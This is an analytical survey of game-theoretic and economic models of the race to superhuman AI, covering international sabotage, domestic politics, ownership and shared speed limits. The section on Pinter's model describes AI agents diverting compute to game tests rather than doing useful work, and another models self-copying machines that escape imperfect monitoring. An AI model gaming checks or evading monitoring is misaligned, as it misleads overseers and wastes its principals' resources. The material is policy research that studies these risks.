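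### When sabotage gives way to cooperation

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), analyzes a sequence of games between the United States and China. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

In an invented example, two states each get a payoff of 5 if both cooperate and 2 if they sabotage each other. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 6 and its victim gets 1. Each state therefore does better by committing sabotage, whatever the other does.

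Root next adds repeated play, possible preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each makes the competition more intense and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate. With the invented payoffs, a state that values each round 10 percent less than the one before gets 50 by cooperating forever. If one act of sabotage leads to mutual sabotage in every later round, the saboteur gets only 24, so it does better by cooperating.

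A wonder weapon can undo this cooperation, because a state that gains permanent dominance need not worry about retaliation in later rounds. Suppose dominance is worth 10 a round, and a state that breaks off cooperation might achieve it before its rival recovers. The state will break off cooperation if its chance of achieving dominance is above 36 percent. Preparing to preempt such a breakthrough makes each state look more dangerous to the other.

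Root's last extension adds risks that accumulate as the technology develops, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation. These risks could create conditions for the two states to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the one-shot example, if the added danger from sabotage by either state lowers both states' payoffs by more than 1, cooperation and mutual sabotage are both equilibria, just as the slow and fast races are in the game by Abraham and colleagues.

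### Whether a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. But then America's nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of a system that could defeat the armies of great powers would also be catastrophic for its makers. Even under control, it would give a few people enormous power over their own country.

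Katzke and Futerman argue that secrecy doesn't remove the risk of attack. If rivals can steal the leader's research, they can keep up and the leader gains little, but if they can't, they have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game of a technology race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. This shows that players consider using force, though they risk much less than a government does.

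They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two payoffs if the row player's number is read first, as is usual, but the intended order is clear from the text.) A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will is at least one in nine. With these payoffs, even very imperfect inspections could be enough for two states to trust each other.

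The result depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for a lone racer, which is low partly because racing invites attack. A leader that expects to finish unnoticed would put this payoff much higher. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project is unlikely to stay secret because it would need vast data centres, a great deal of energy and many specialists. But they acknowledge that hiding one might become easier if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less hardware.

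They also give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If secrecy removes the danger of war and, as they assume, each state cares only about survival, racing gives the United States a 90 percent chance of survival and holding back gives it 80 percent, so it races. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building the technology was below 10 percent. Their argument can therefore still hold under secrecy, but each state would have to be 90 percent confident in the other's restraint rather than 11 percent, and secrecy is what makes restraint hardest to check.

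If a state wants dominance for its own sake, the argument may fail entirely. Suppose the leader values the present balance at 1 and loss of control at 0. If it has a 90 percent chance of keeping control and no risk of discovery, it races whenever dominance is worth more than about 1.1, even if it is certain that its rival is holding back. If there is also a 50 percent chance that rivals will discover the project and start a ruinous war, dominance has to be worth more than about 2.2. When both states reason like a leader with no risk of discovery, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

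Katzke and Futerman's conclusion still partly holds because of the risk of losing control. They argue that only a very sudden leap in capability could produce a decisive advantage, and that control would be hardest to maintain during such a leap. A secret project would also have less outside scrutiny. If the leader's chance of keeping control fell to 50 percent, dominance would have to be worth more than twice the present balance to justify the attempt, even with no risk of discovery. That would deter a cautious government but perhaps not an ambitious one. The leader also only has to believe that nobody has noticed to go ahead. If it is wrong, its rivals may discover the project when it is nearly finished and have very little time to find out what it is.

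### How long sabotage can prevent dominance

No single state becomes dominant as long as sabotage deters or defeats every attempt at dominance. Rivals who intervene against fully autonomous research also delay one of the likelier ways of losing control of the technology. The technology may then remain unbuilt, or several states may build it slowly while watching one another.

How long this lasts depends on how often someone tries. Suppose each bid for dominance has a 10 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of ending in war, and otherwise leaves the standoff as it was. The outcomes after ten years would be:

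| Frequency of bids | Standoff intact | A bid has succeeded | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every year | 20% | 54% | 27% |
| A 10 percent chance of one each year | 86% | 9% | 5% |

The standoff therefore has to discourage nearly all bids, because even good defences will eventually fail if states keep testing them. At a constant hazard rate, dominance or war eventually occurs in both rows. To rule out dominance permanently, the chance of a successful bid would have to fall towards zero quickly enough, or the states would have to replace the standoff with an arrangement that doesn't depend on sabotage.

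AI might also make successful bids more likely over time. The proposal assumes, as Wildeford describes, that AI strengthens both cyber offence and defence. This implies that the leader may become the best saboteur, able to protect its own project while disabling everyone else's. Sabotage would then help the leader stay ahead instead of restraining it.

A leader that expects to be sabotaged as it nears success also has a reason to rush the final stage of development, when it most needs to be careful. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that the advantage of being first would turn deterrence into pressure to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the rival does. Rivals could reduce the leader's incentive to rush by intervening earlier, but they would then sabotage more projects that would never have led to dominance, and each attack could start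 a war.

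## Domestic politics, markets and property rights

Models of deterrence treat each state as a single decision-maker. But voters, rulers, companies and owners within a state want different things, and a technology that shifts power between states will also shift power among these groups. Some people hope that those who stand to lose will stop their own country from building it. Others hope that laws, elections and markets will keep it under broad human control after someone builds it. These hopes need separate arguments, since a country might fail to prevent a technology and still govern it well.

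### Voters with old skills

*Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996) attributes economic stagnation to the political influence of people with a stake in the old technology. An earlier version of the theory, *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1992), describes the voting in detail. In the model, everyone works for three periods, and someone who spends the first two with the same technology can manage it in the third. Managers earn more when they can hire more young workers. Each period, voters decide whether anyone may start learning a newer, better technology.

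Suppose a manager and four workers produce 2 units. The manager keeps 1 and each worker gets 0.25. If one worker leaves to learn the new technology, output falls to about 1.73, so the manager keeps 0.87 and the three remaining workers get 0.29 each. Managers, and middle-aged people about to become managers, therefore tend to vote to ban the technology. Older workers without special skills tend to vote against a ban, and so do the young, who would earn more over their lives without one. If the three age groups are equally large and all the young oppose a ban, it passes only with the votes of more than three quarters of everyone else.

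In the 1992 version, the skills people start with determine whether such a majority exists. If it does, the ban can last forever, because the young have only old technologies to learn and grow up to defend them. With other starting skills, the economy keeps growing. In the 1996 article, stagnation and growth alternate in a long cycle, because those who introduced the last technology keep the next one illegal until they leave the economy. A permanent ban would prevent a superhuman technology, while the cycle would only delay it.

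The result depends on the winners being unable to compensate the losers. If a technology raised total income by 20 and cost the managers 5, the winners could give them 6 and everyone would vote for it. Krusell and Ríos-Rull exclude such payments because voters can't trust a government to make them later, and they warn that allowing payments might fundamentally change the predictions.

The paper mentions typesetters, who delayed computerized typesetting quite successfully in many industrial countries. Superhuman AI would devalue far more people's skills, so a majority for a ban is easier to imagine. But the paper's model has no foreign rivals, and it doesn't distinguish using a technology from developing it, although a government could still build AI for the army after a ban on its use in offices.

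### Rulers who fear for their position

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubt that lost income explains much of the blocking of new technologies. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, failed to stop mechanization. And a group powerful enough to ban a technology could often do better by allowing it and taxing the proceeds. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that groups block a technology when they hold political power and expect to lose it if the technology is adopted.

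In their model, a monopolist also rules the country. It stays in power with probability *q* if it blocks a rival's better technology, and with a probability *s*, no higher than *q*, if it allows it. It blocks if

$$(q - s)T + \Pi - sR > C$$

Here *T* is what it can collect from the citizens while in power and Π is its profit from the old technology. *R* is the tax it could collect from the new producer, and *C* is the cost of blocking.

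Suppose *T* is 50, Π is 10 and *R* is 15. If the ruler has a 90 percent chance of keeping power whether or not it blocks the new technology, the left side is −3.5, and the ruler would not block even if blocking were free. If the new technology lowers that chance to 60 percent and the monopoly profit stays the same, the left side is 16, and the ruler blocks if the cost is below 16.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why some landowners resisted industry in the nineteenth century and others did not. Industry threatened rents and land prices throughout Europe. Landowners in Britain and Germany expected to stay in power and did not resist it, while the elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared losing power and resisted it. By 1850 Germany had 5,856 kilometres of railway, and the Russian Empire had 501. Four countries are too few to confirm this explanation, and Acemoglu and Robinson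 call their account of why some elites felt safer than others speculative.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, add that moderately secure rulers block new technology more than either very secure or very insecure ones. Citizens in this version can replace the ruler with some effort, and tend to need less of it after a new technology has caused upheaval. The technology may enrich the ruler's opponents, for example, or make unrest harder to predict, so that an army that used to guard two dangerous regions has to cover ten.

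The following numbers are invented to show the pattern. Holding power is worth 100 with the old technology and 110 with the new one.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power: block / innovate | Expected value: block / innovate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces strong rivals | 20% / 30% | 20 / 33 | Innovate |
| Fairly secure | 90% / 60% | 90 / 66 | Block |
| Almost impossible to remove | 99% / 97% | 99 / 107 | Innovate |

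A ruler with strong rivals will probably lose power by holding the country back, because the citizens can easily find a replacement who won't. The ruler in the last row has little to fear from upheaval. The ruler in the middle row is the only one with a secure position that the technology could destroy.

### Foreign pressure

Blocking becomes less attractive when a country has dangerous neighbours, because falling behind in technology makes the country easier to invade. Russia is Acemoglu and Robinson's main example. The tsars opposed industry and even railways because they expected economic change to bring political change. After losing the Crimean War in 1856, they saw how vulnerable this policy had made them and reversed it. Industry then brought the unrest they had feared, which culminated in the revolution of 1905.

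In the middle row of the table, blocking is worth 90 to the ruler and innovating is worth 66. Now suppose a backward country may lose a war, and defeat would remove the ruler from power, while a modern country is safe. Once the chance of defeat exceeds about 27 percent, blocking is worth less than innovating, and the ruler stops blocking even though innovation is as risky at home as before.

The danger of blocking depends on what the neighbour does. Suppose two such rulers are neighbours and a country that blocks alone has a 40 percent chance of defeat. If both block, neither is in danger and each gets 90. If one innovates, the other gets 54 by blocking and 66 by innovating, so it innovates too. Mutual blocking and mutual innovation are therefore both equilibria, even without a treaty.

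However, a ruler who innovates alone may also gain from a neighbour's weakness. A ruler who expects this gain to exceed 24 innovates even when the neighbour blocks, so mutual blocking is no longer an equilibrium. The prospect of dominating a rival would presumably be worth more than that to many rulers. Domestic opposition is therefore least likely to stop a technology that offers dominance.

Russia also had time to learn from its defeat. Between 1860 and 1913, its industrial output per person rose from 8 to 20, while Germany's rose from 15 to 85, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Russia still remained independent. A state that lost a race for a decisive technology might not get a second chance, so it would have to respond to a warning and stop blocking the technology before it lost.

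In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) expects that Western governments won't slow AI down, partly because of competition with China and partly because pensions and healthcare depend on economic growth, which has weakened while populations age. At present birth rates, 100 South Koreans alive today will have only 5 great-grandchildren. The US Treasury puts the government's unfunded obligations over 75 years at $79.5 trillion. Carvalho argues that governments can't cut pensions or healthcare without a voter revolt, so they will treat AI as a lifeline.

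In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, a government that will lose the next election unless the economy grows has strong rivals, so it should innovate. But this assumes voters expect to benefit from the growth. If most expected AI to take their jobs, the same government might win votes by blocking it. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 aren't evidence for either view, because the companies chose them.

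### Machines that copy themselves

A country that builds the technology may hope that markets will keep it useful to people, because firms earn money by making what people want. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) tests this hope in a model economy where machines make both consumer goods and more machines. The AI in each machine first makes a fixed number of copies of the machine, including its own software, and then makes goods for people. People own the firms and the electricity. They can unplug any machine, but they can't rewrite its software.

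For example, suppose a million machines sharing all the electricity produce 2 million units a period. They use 1 million to replace themselves, and people consume the rest. Three million machines sharing the same electricity would produce 3 million units, just enough to replace themselves, with nothing left for people. (In general, *H* million machines produce 4*H*/(1 + *H*) million units.)

Now a copying error creates a few machines that make 1.1 copies of themselves instead of 1. If they get as much electricity as the others, their number grows by 10 percent per generation, and after 50 generations there are 117 times as many. Ely and Szentes call a market equilibrium evolutionarily stable if such variants can't spread when a few of them appear. Whether they spread depends on what buyers know about the machines:

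| What buyers can observe | What happens in market equilibrium | Which equilibria are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine's software | People consume as much as possible | Some of them |
| Nothing | People consume as much as possible, or nothing | Only those with no consumption |
| A noisy measure of how many copies a machine made | People consume as much as possible, or nothing | Only those with no consumption |

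When software is transparent, the market can price faulty machines, which copy themselves too much, separately from good ones. If faulty machines sell for nothing, a firm running one would earn nothing from its copies and would use electricity worth 1 to make consumer goods worth 0.9, so it leaves the machine unplugged. But if they sell for the same price as good machines, the firm loses nothing by running them, and they spread. Transparency therefore allows a stable economy that serves people, but doesn't guarantee one.

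When buyers can't tell the machines apart, every machine gets the same amount of electricity, and the ones that copy themselves more take over. This stops only when machines use all their output to make more machines, because then no variant can divert more output to grow faster.

Good but imperfect monitoring can fail to prevent this. Suppose buyers measure how many copies each machine makes, with an error of at most 0.1 and with errors close to that maximum increasingly rare. A normal machine, which makes one copy, is never measured above 1.1, so buyers can unplug all the copies of any machine that is. A variant that makes 1.1 copies is measured above 1.1 half the time, so it dies out. A variant that makes 1.01 copies is measured above 1.1 only 0.5 percent of the time, and its numbers still grow by about 0.5 percent a generation.

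A deviation that is ten times smaller is detected a hundred times less often, but it gives the machine an advantage only ten times smaller. So however precise the measurement is, some deviation is small enough to spread. This is why, in the main theorem, the only stable equilibrium under imperfect monitoring leaves people with nothing.

The proof needs extreme errors to be very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch 5 percent of the machines that make 1.01 copies, and the variant would shrink by about 4 percent a generation. Such a sharp limit on errors may be unusual, but the example shows that the theorem doesn't cover every imperfect monitor. The theorem also doesn't specify how fast the variant grows. At 0.5 percent a generation, it takes about 140 generations to double, so people have some time to notice that they are getting poorer.

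*The Selfish Machine*, which replies to a similar argument by Dan Hendrycks, points out that people with foresight choose which AI systems to keep. They can select for obedience, as breeders select for docility, so even a ruthless market may not favour selfish systems. The paper agrees that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

But the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model also want machines that serve people, and they fail to get them because they can't see small deviations. Foresight would help more if people used it to change how the machines reproduce. A factory that installed a tested master copy of the software on every new machine would stop errors from passing from one generation to the next. Companies that distribute AI models from a stored original already work roughly like this. An AI system that designed and trained its own successors would be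 closer to Ely and Szentes's machines.

### Whether prices can restrain an AI

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) keeps the AI's aims fixed instead of letting selection change them. A firm's AI agent divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent values the firm's profit as well as its own score.

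Prices restrain this agent to some extent. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable at the margin, so each agent has a reason to do more of it. But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits all firms, which would destroy income without affecting the agents' scores.

Suppose an extra hour of useful work adds 10 to profit when few agents divert capacity, and an hour of gaming tests is worth 8 to the agent. The agent then does useful work. If many agents divert capacity, lower wages raise the value of the useful hour to 11, but the chance of losing all income rises to 30 percent. The useful hour is then worth an expected 7.7, so the agent keeps gaming tests. Either situation can therefore sustain itself. If the chance of loss rose only to 20 percent, the useful hour would be worth 8.8,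 and the agents would return to useful work.

Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium if the risk is constant. When diversion affects the risk, equilibria with little diversion can exist alongside equilibria with a lot. Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible values for the model, and their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence because it relies on the judgement of the kind of system under study, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

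More checking of AI agents doesn't always help. If all firms check more, their agents do more useful work, so the firms compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. Pinter finds that moving some money from new AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off.

This restraint works only on an AI that cares about its firm's profit. Also, in the model, a disaster can cause only lost output, so the model can't show that markets would keep control of an AI that wanted to take over.

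### Owners who no longer need workers

AI that serves its owners perfectly might still leave most people without power. In a worst case that Carvalho presents as a tail risk rather than a forecast, a few AI companies come to dominate the economy. To stay ahead of China, the government exempts them from rules on land, energy and data, and gives them money and protection. They can then borrow more cheaply than other firms, and they use this advantage to buy up suppliers and customers.

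AI suppliers can also exploit firms that depend on them. Say a company saves 100 a year by replacing its accountants with AI that costs 20. Once the accountants have left and found other work, the supplier can raise its price to nearly 100, and the company has no better choice than to pay. Competing suppliers can't do this unless they collude. Carvalho acknowledges that cheap models such as DeepSeek's R1 made this part of his scenario less likely, though companies that sell applications built on cheap models could still become very powerful.

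His argument about democracy doesn't depend on AI companies being few. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, elites gave up wealth and power partly because they needed workers and feared revolts. If a welfare programme would cost the owners 15 and a general strike to demand it would cost them 30, they pay for the programme. If machines do nearly all the work, a strike might cost them only 2, so they refuse. AI surveillance could weaken revolts as well. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases reduce further unrest.

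Owners might even leave the market. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm the family's land and run its household. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the government can't tax its sales, profits or employees.

A government could still tax the land, the factory and the robots, which are all hard to hide. Carvalho argues more convincingly that it might lose the power or the will to make the family pay. The majority could use elections to insist on the tax for as long as officials, police and soldiers obeyed the elected government. But if robots replaced the police and soldiers too, whoever controlled the robots could ignore the election results. He suggests that countries strengthen their institutions before this happens, for example by choosing some legislators by lot, which would make it harder for rich donors to influence who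 becomes a legislator.

### Saving for a share of AI

People who expect ownership to matter this much have a reason to invest early. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that save because the wealthier they are when AI takes over people's work, the larger their share of AI labour will be.

Households in the same country can race each other for shares of AI labour by saving more. Suppose two households each have wealth of 50, and AI labour will be worth 100 in total, divided in proportion to wealth. If one saves another 10, its share rises from 50 to about 54.5 percent. If both do, each still gets half but has consumed 10 less. The paper describes this competition for shares as zero-sum, though AI also raises total output in its model.

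The competition should also raise interest rates. Someone who lends money instead of holding capital gives up a claim on future AI labour, and will want compensation for that on top of the usual return. Poorer households, which live mostly on their wages, have little to save and would lose those wages. So even if nobody breaks a law or seizes anything, control of AI may go mainly to those who are already rich.

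### Whether property would last

Saving for a share makes sense only if courts and governments will honour it. The best reason to expect this is that powerful parties also need law to trade, borrow and settle disputes with one another. An owner who helps to rob a weaker one may also be the next victim. Carvalho quotes Adam Smith's account of how inequality among herders gave rise to civil government, which then protected that inequality. On this view, new owners of AI, and perhaps AI systems that held property themselves, would keep the rules that secure their own wealth, and the same rules would protect what ordinary people had.

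People might not need to keep a large share of the economy to end up richer. If they own 40 percent of an economy that then grows a hundredfold, 1 percent of the new economy is worth 2.5 times what they had before. Leaving them that share would cost the powerful very little.

The argument works best when robbing the weak would make the strong fear each other. Suppose strong parties own 95 percent of all property and weak ones own 5 percent. Seizing the rest would increase the strong parties' property by about 5.3 percent. If each then had to spend more than 5.3 percent of its original property on guarding against the others, they would do better to leave the weak alone. If the weak owned 30 percent, the strong could gain about 43 percent, and only much greater mutual fear would deter them. The weak might therefore be safest from seizure after they had lost most of their share.

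Even a small share is at risk if the powerful can take one group's property without making each other fear for their own. Colonial governments confiscated land from indigenous peoples while enforcing property law among settlers. Settlers had little reason to fear the same treatment because it was clear which group the confiscations applied to. The line between people and AI systems, or between one country's citizens and everyone else, could be just as clear.

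Owners can also keep legal title to their property but lose most of what made it valuable. British landowners kept their land through the Industrial Revolution. But in 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had protected their grain from foreign competition, and from the 1870s imports drove down rents and land prices. The landowners lost their wealth slowly and kept considerable political power into the twentieth century. German landowners allied with industrialists and obtained tariffs that shielded them from the worst of these losses. The Russian elite held on to its old privileges for longer and then faced a revolution.

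These owners had political power as well as law to protect them. Most people who own a house or a pension have only one vote each and would depend on elections that still worked, so Carvalho's argument about democracy matters for property too. If governments no longer needed the public's work, taxes or military service, they could leave every property title in place and change the taxes, or let the new owners set the prices of whatever people needed.

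In the equilibrium of Ely and Szentes's model where machines make only machines, people still own every firm and all the electricity, and nobody has broken any property law. But machines and electricity both have a price of zero, so what people own buys them nothing.

The argument that the powerful need law also assumes several powerful parties. A single dominant holder could enforce its own claims and would have no equal to fear. It might keep property law for convenience, or because it cared about the people who relied on it, but rivals could no longer force it to. Persistent property rights may help keep a contested world peaceful, but they can't be the reason no one becomes dominant.

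## Common rules, open access and shared prizes

Property law can divide the gains from a superhuman technology only after somebody has built it. Other institutions could change the race itself by limiting its speed, making rivals share their discoveries, or dividing the prize in advance. Each of these measures can make a race safer but may still leave a single winner.

### One speed limit for everyone

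In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan asks how much more slowly AI companies would develop AI if the same rule bound them all. The model covers three labs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety gets a fixed 5 percent, and each lab decides once, at the start, how much to use for capability research.

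Running a capable system adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more, because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research gradually reduces both dangers. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, each lab's business is worth 1, and one lab also wins commercial leadership, worth another 3. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals that are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning this prize, compared with one third if all three tie.

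| | Computing power spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the danger to the others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule binds all three and may delay them by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

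If a common rule also required every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4 percent. Gan takes the figures of 18 months and 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the whole calibration as an illustration.

In this model, the common rule delays the technology by about four years and makes losing control much less likely. One of the three labs still wins the prize, and each has the same chance of winning as before.

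### Why the contest matters so much

When a lab delays by a month, it loses about 0.25 percent of its expected payoff by waiting and another 2.5 percent by falling behind in the contest. The delay makes catastrophe less likely for all three labs, but the lab counts only its own third of the benefit. It therefore accepts the delay only if the total safety benefit is at least three times its own loss, or 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent.

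If speed no longer affected the prize, the required benefit would be only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent. If the contest remained but each lab counted the benefit to the others, the required benefit would be 2.75 percent. Under a common rule it is 0.25 percent, because a lab that slows down does not fall behind the others.

The contest between labs and their failure to account for the danger to others multiply each other's effects, so the share of the improvement attributed to solving each problem depends on which one a government solves first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If labs first take the danger to others into account, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then contributes only 39 percent of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest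 contributes 65 percent.

With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of the improvement if done first and 20 percent if done second. The average is 44 percent, so the danger that labs ignore becomes the larger problem.

Part of this result follows from how Gan calibrated the model. The paper assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to the level needed to explain that share. Labs might have other reasons to do so much research. For example, better AI models bring in revenue during the race, but Gan's model leaves this revenue out and so attributes its effect to the contest.

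### Where the calibration fails

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest can explain the assumed 50 percent. The danger is then so small that impatience and disregard for others would push labs past 50 percent even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of a 5 to 10 percent chance of catastrophe, though these don't assume a full-speed race, which would presumably be more dangerous.

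The fit also fails if a full-speed race takes less than about 13 months. In such a short race, each month at a dangerous level carries a lot of risk, so hurrying through can be safer than lingering. In a nine-month race, a lab whose rivals spend 50 percent on capability research would do better either to almost stop or to go as fast as possible. If the contest keeps its original strength, labs in a nine-month race spend 95 percent, the most the model allows.

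The common rule looks good largely because safety research stays effective for years. In the calibration, each year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. After 18 months, the danger at a given level is 21 percent of what it would have been without the research, and after 69 months it is 0.3 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

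The rule would also be extremely hard to enforce. It limits capability research to about 0.06 percent of a lab's computing power for nearly six years, while that computing power doubles every six months. Suppose one lab secretly raises its share to 0.33 percent. It finishes 14 months before the others and has a 59 percent chance of winning the prize, which raises its stake from 2 to about 2.8. The chance of catastrophe rises only from 6 to 8 percent, so the lab is better off cheating. To catch it, inspectors would have to notice that the lab had moved about a quarter of one percent of its computing power to capability research.

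One lab slowing down alone would not help much either. If it slows to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved by the common rule. With a smaller prize, the rivals might even speed up if one lab slowed slightly.

### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds that labs would together slow down as much as under a common rule if all of them published every capability finding immediately. They would then work from the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead. A lab would still ignore the danger its research caused the others, but it would also ignore the time its research saved them, and the two omissions would cancel out.

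This is one of the few arrangements that removes a lead rather than just slowing the leader. But companies with the same knowledge can still differ in how many chips they own and how widely they have deployed their systems, two of the three gaps in Sytsma's model.

Publication also has to be immediate. In early 2026, open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A lab that publishes its work that late can finish four months before two evenly matched rivals, which raises its chance of winning from a third to 40 percent in Gan's calibration. Keeping some research private gives a lab a lead in the same way.

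Each lab would therefore like the others to publish while it keeps its own work secret. Gan treats full publication as a benchmark and doesn't claim that labs would keep to it without enforcement. A government could require publication, but only from companies it can regulate. A foreign lab could then read everything those companies published and keep its own findings secret, as the leading project does in Kokotajlo's example. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, and its hazard covers only loss of control, not the harm that people could do with published methods.

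Helping a weaker rival catch up can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that compete for a decisive military or political advantage. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a version of the technology it understands well, or deploy a stronger and riskier one.

If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is very weak, the follower holds back from taking risks, and helping it catch up adds a second state that might take them. If the states are bitter enemies and the follower is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and helping it catch up reduces the shared danger. The United States could therefore make both countries safer by sharing a dangerous technology with a hostile and nearly equal rival, while sharing it with a follower that is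 friendlier or far behind might do harm. States usually choose whom to share with in roughly the opposite way.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of control:

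- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and corrects problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

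The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The same article lists Microsoft's chief executive among those who attended the meeting without signing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

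The signatories later agreed on dates. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these milestones, none of which concerns the speed of AI development.

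Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model, in which each lab still chooses how much capability research to do and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs kept capability research at 50 percent instead of raising it to 75 percent in response to the greater safety.

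Labs respond similarly if audits make safety research more productive. If the research became 25 percent more effective, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent at the original speed, but because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

In Gan's calibration, faster racing cancels only part of the benefit. Stafford and colleagues find that it can sometimes outweigh the benefit. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious system with a 2 percent chance of disaster or a stronger one with a 20 percent chance, and will accept a risk of up to 10 percent for the extra strength. If safety research cuts the stronger system's risk to 8 percent, the state deploys it, and the danger rises from 2 to 8 percent. If research cuts the risk to 1 percent, everyone is safer. If the state hated its rival enough to deploy the stronger system even at 20 percent, any reduction in that risk would help.

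Gan's argument is weakest in assuming that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it. A real company that promises to fix whatever its auditor finds may have to stop work while it does so, much as OpenAI stopped a training run in September. The accord could therefore cause delays that the model cannot represent, although a company could choose a lenient auditor to avoid them.

Audits could do more if rivals saw the results, because pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on finding out quickly when a rival speeds up. But the accord's auditors report to the board of the company they examine, and the text doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. Sharing the results among the signatories would be a small change to the text, but it might run into antitrust law. Gan notes that even the planned meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

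### Giving the prize away

Rivals might also race less recklessly if winning mattered less. Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to give much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team can win by neglecting safety. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams.

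Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, so each firm thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Each firm values a dollar given to good causes 80 percent as much as a dollar it keeps.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 54% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.64 |

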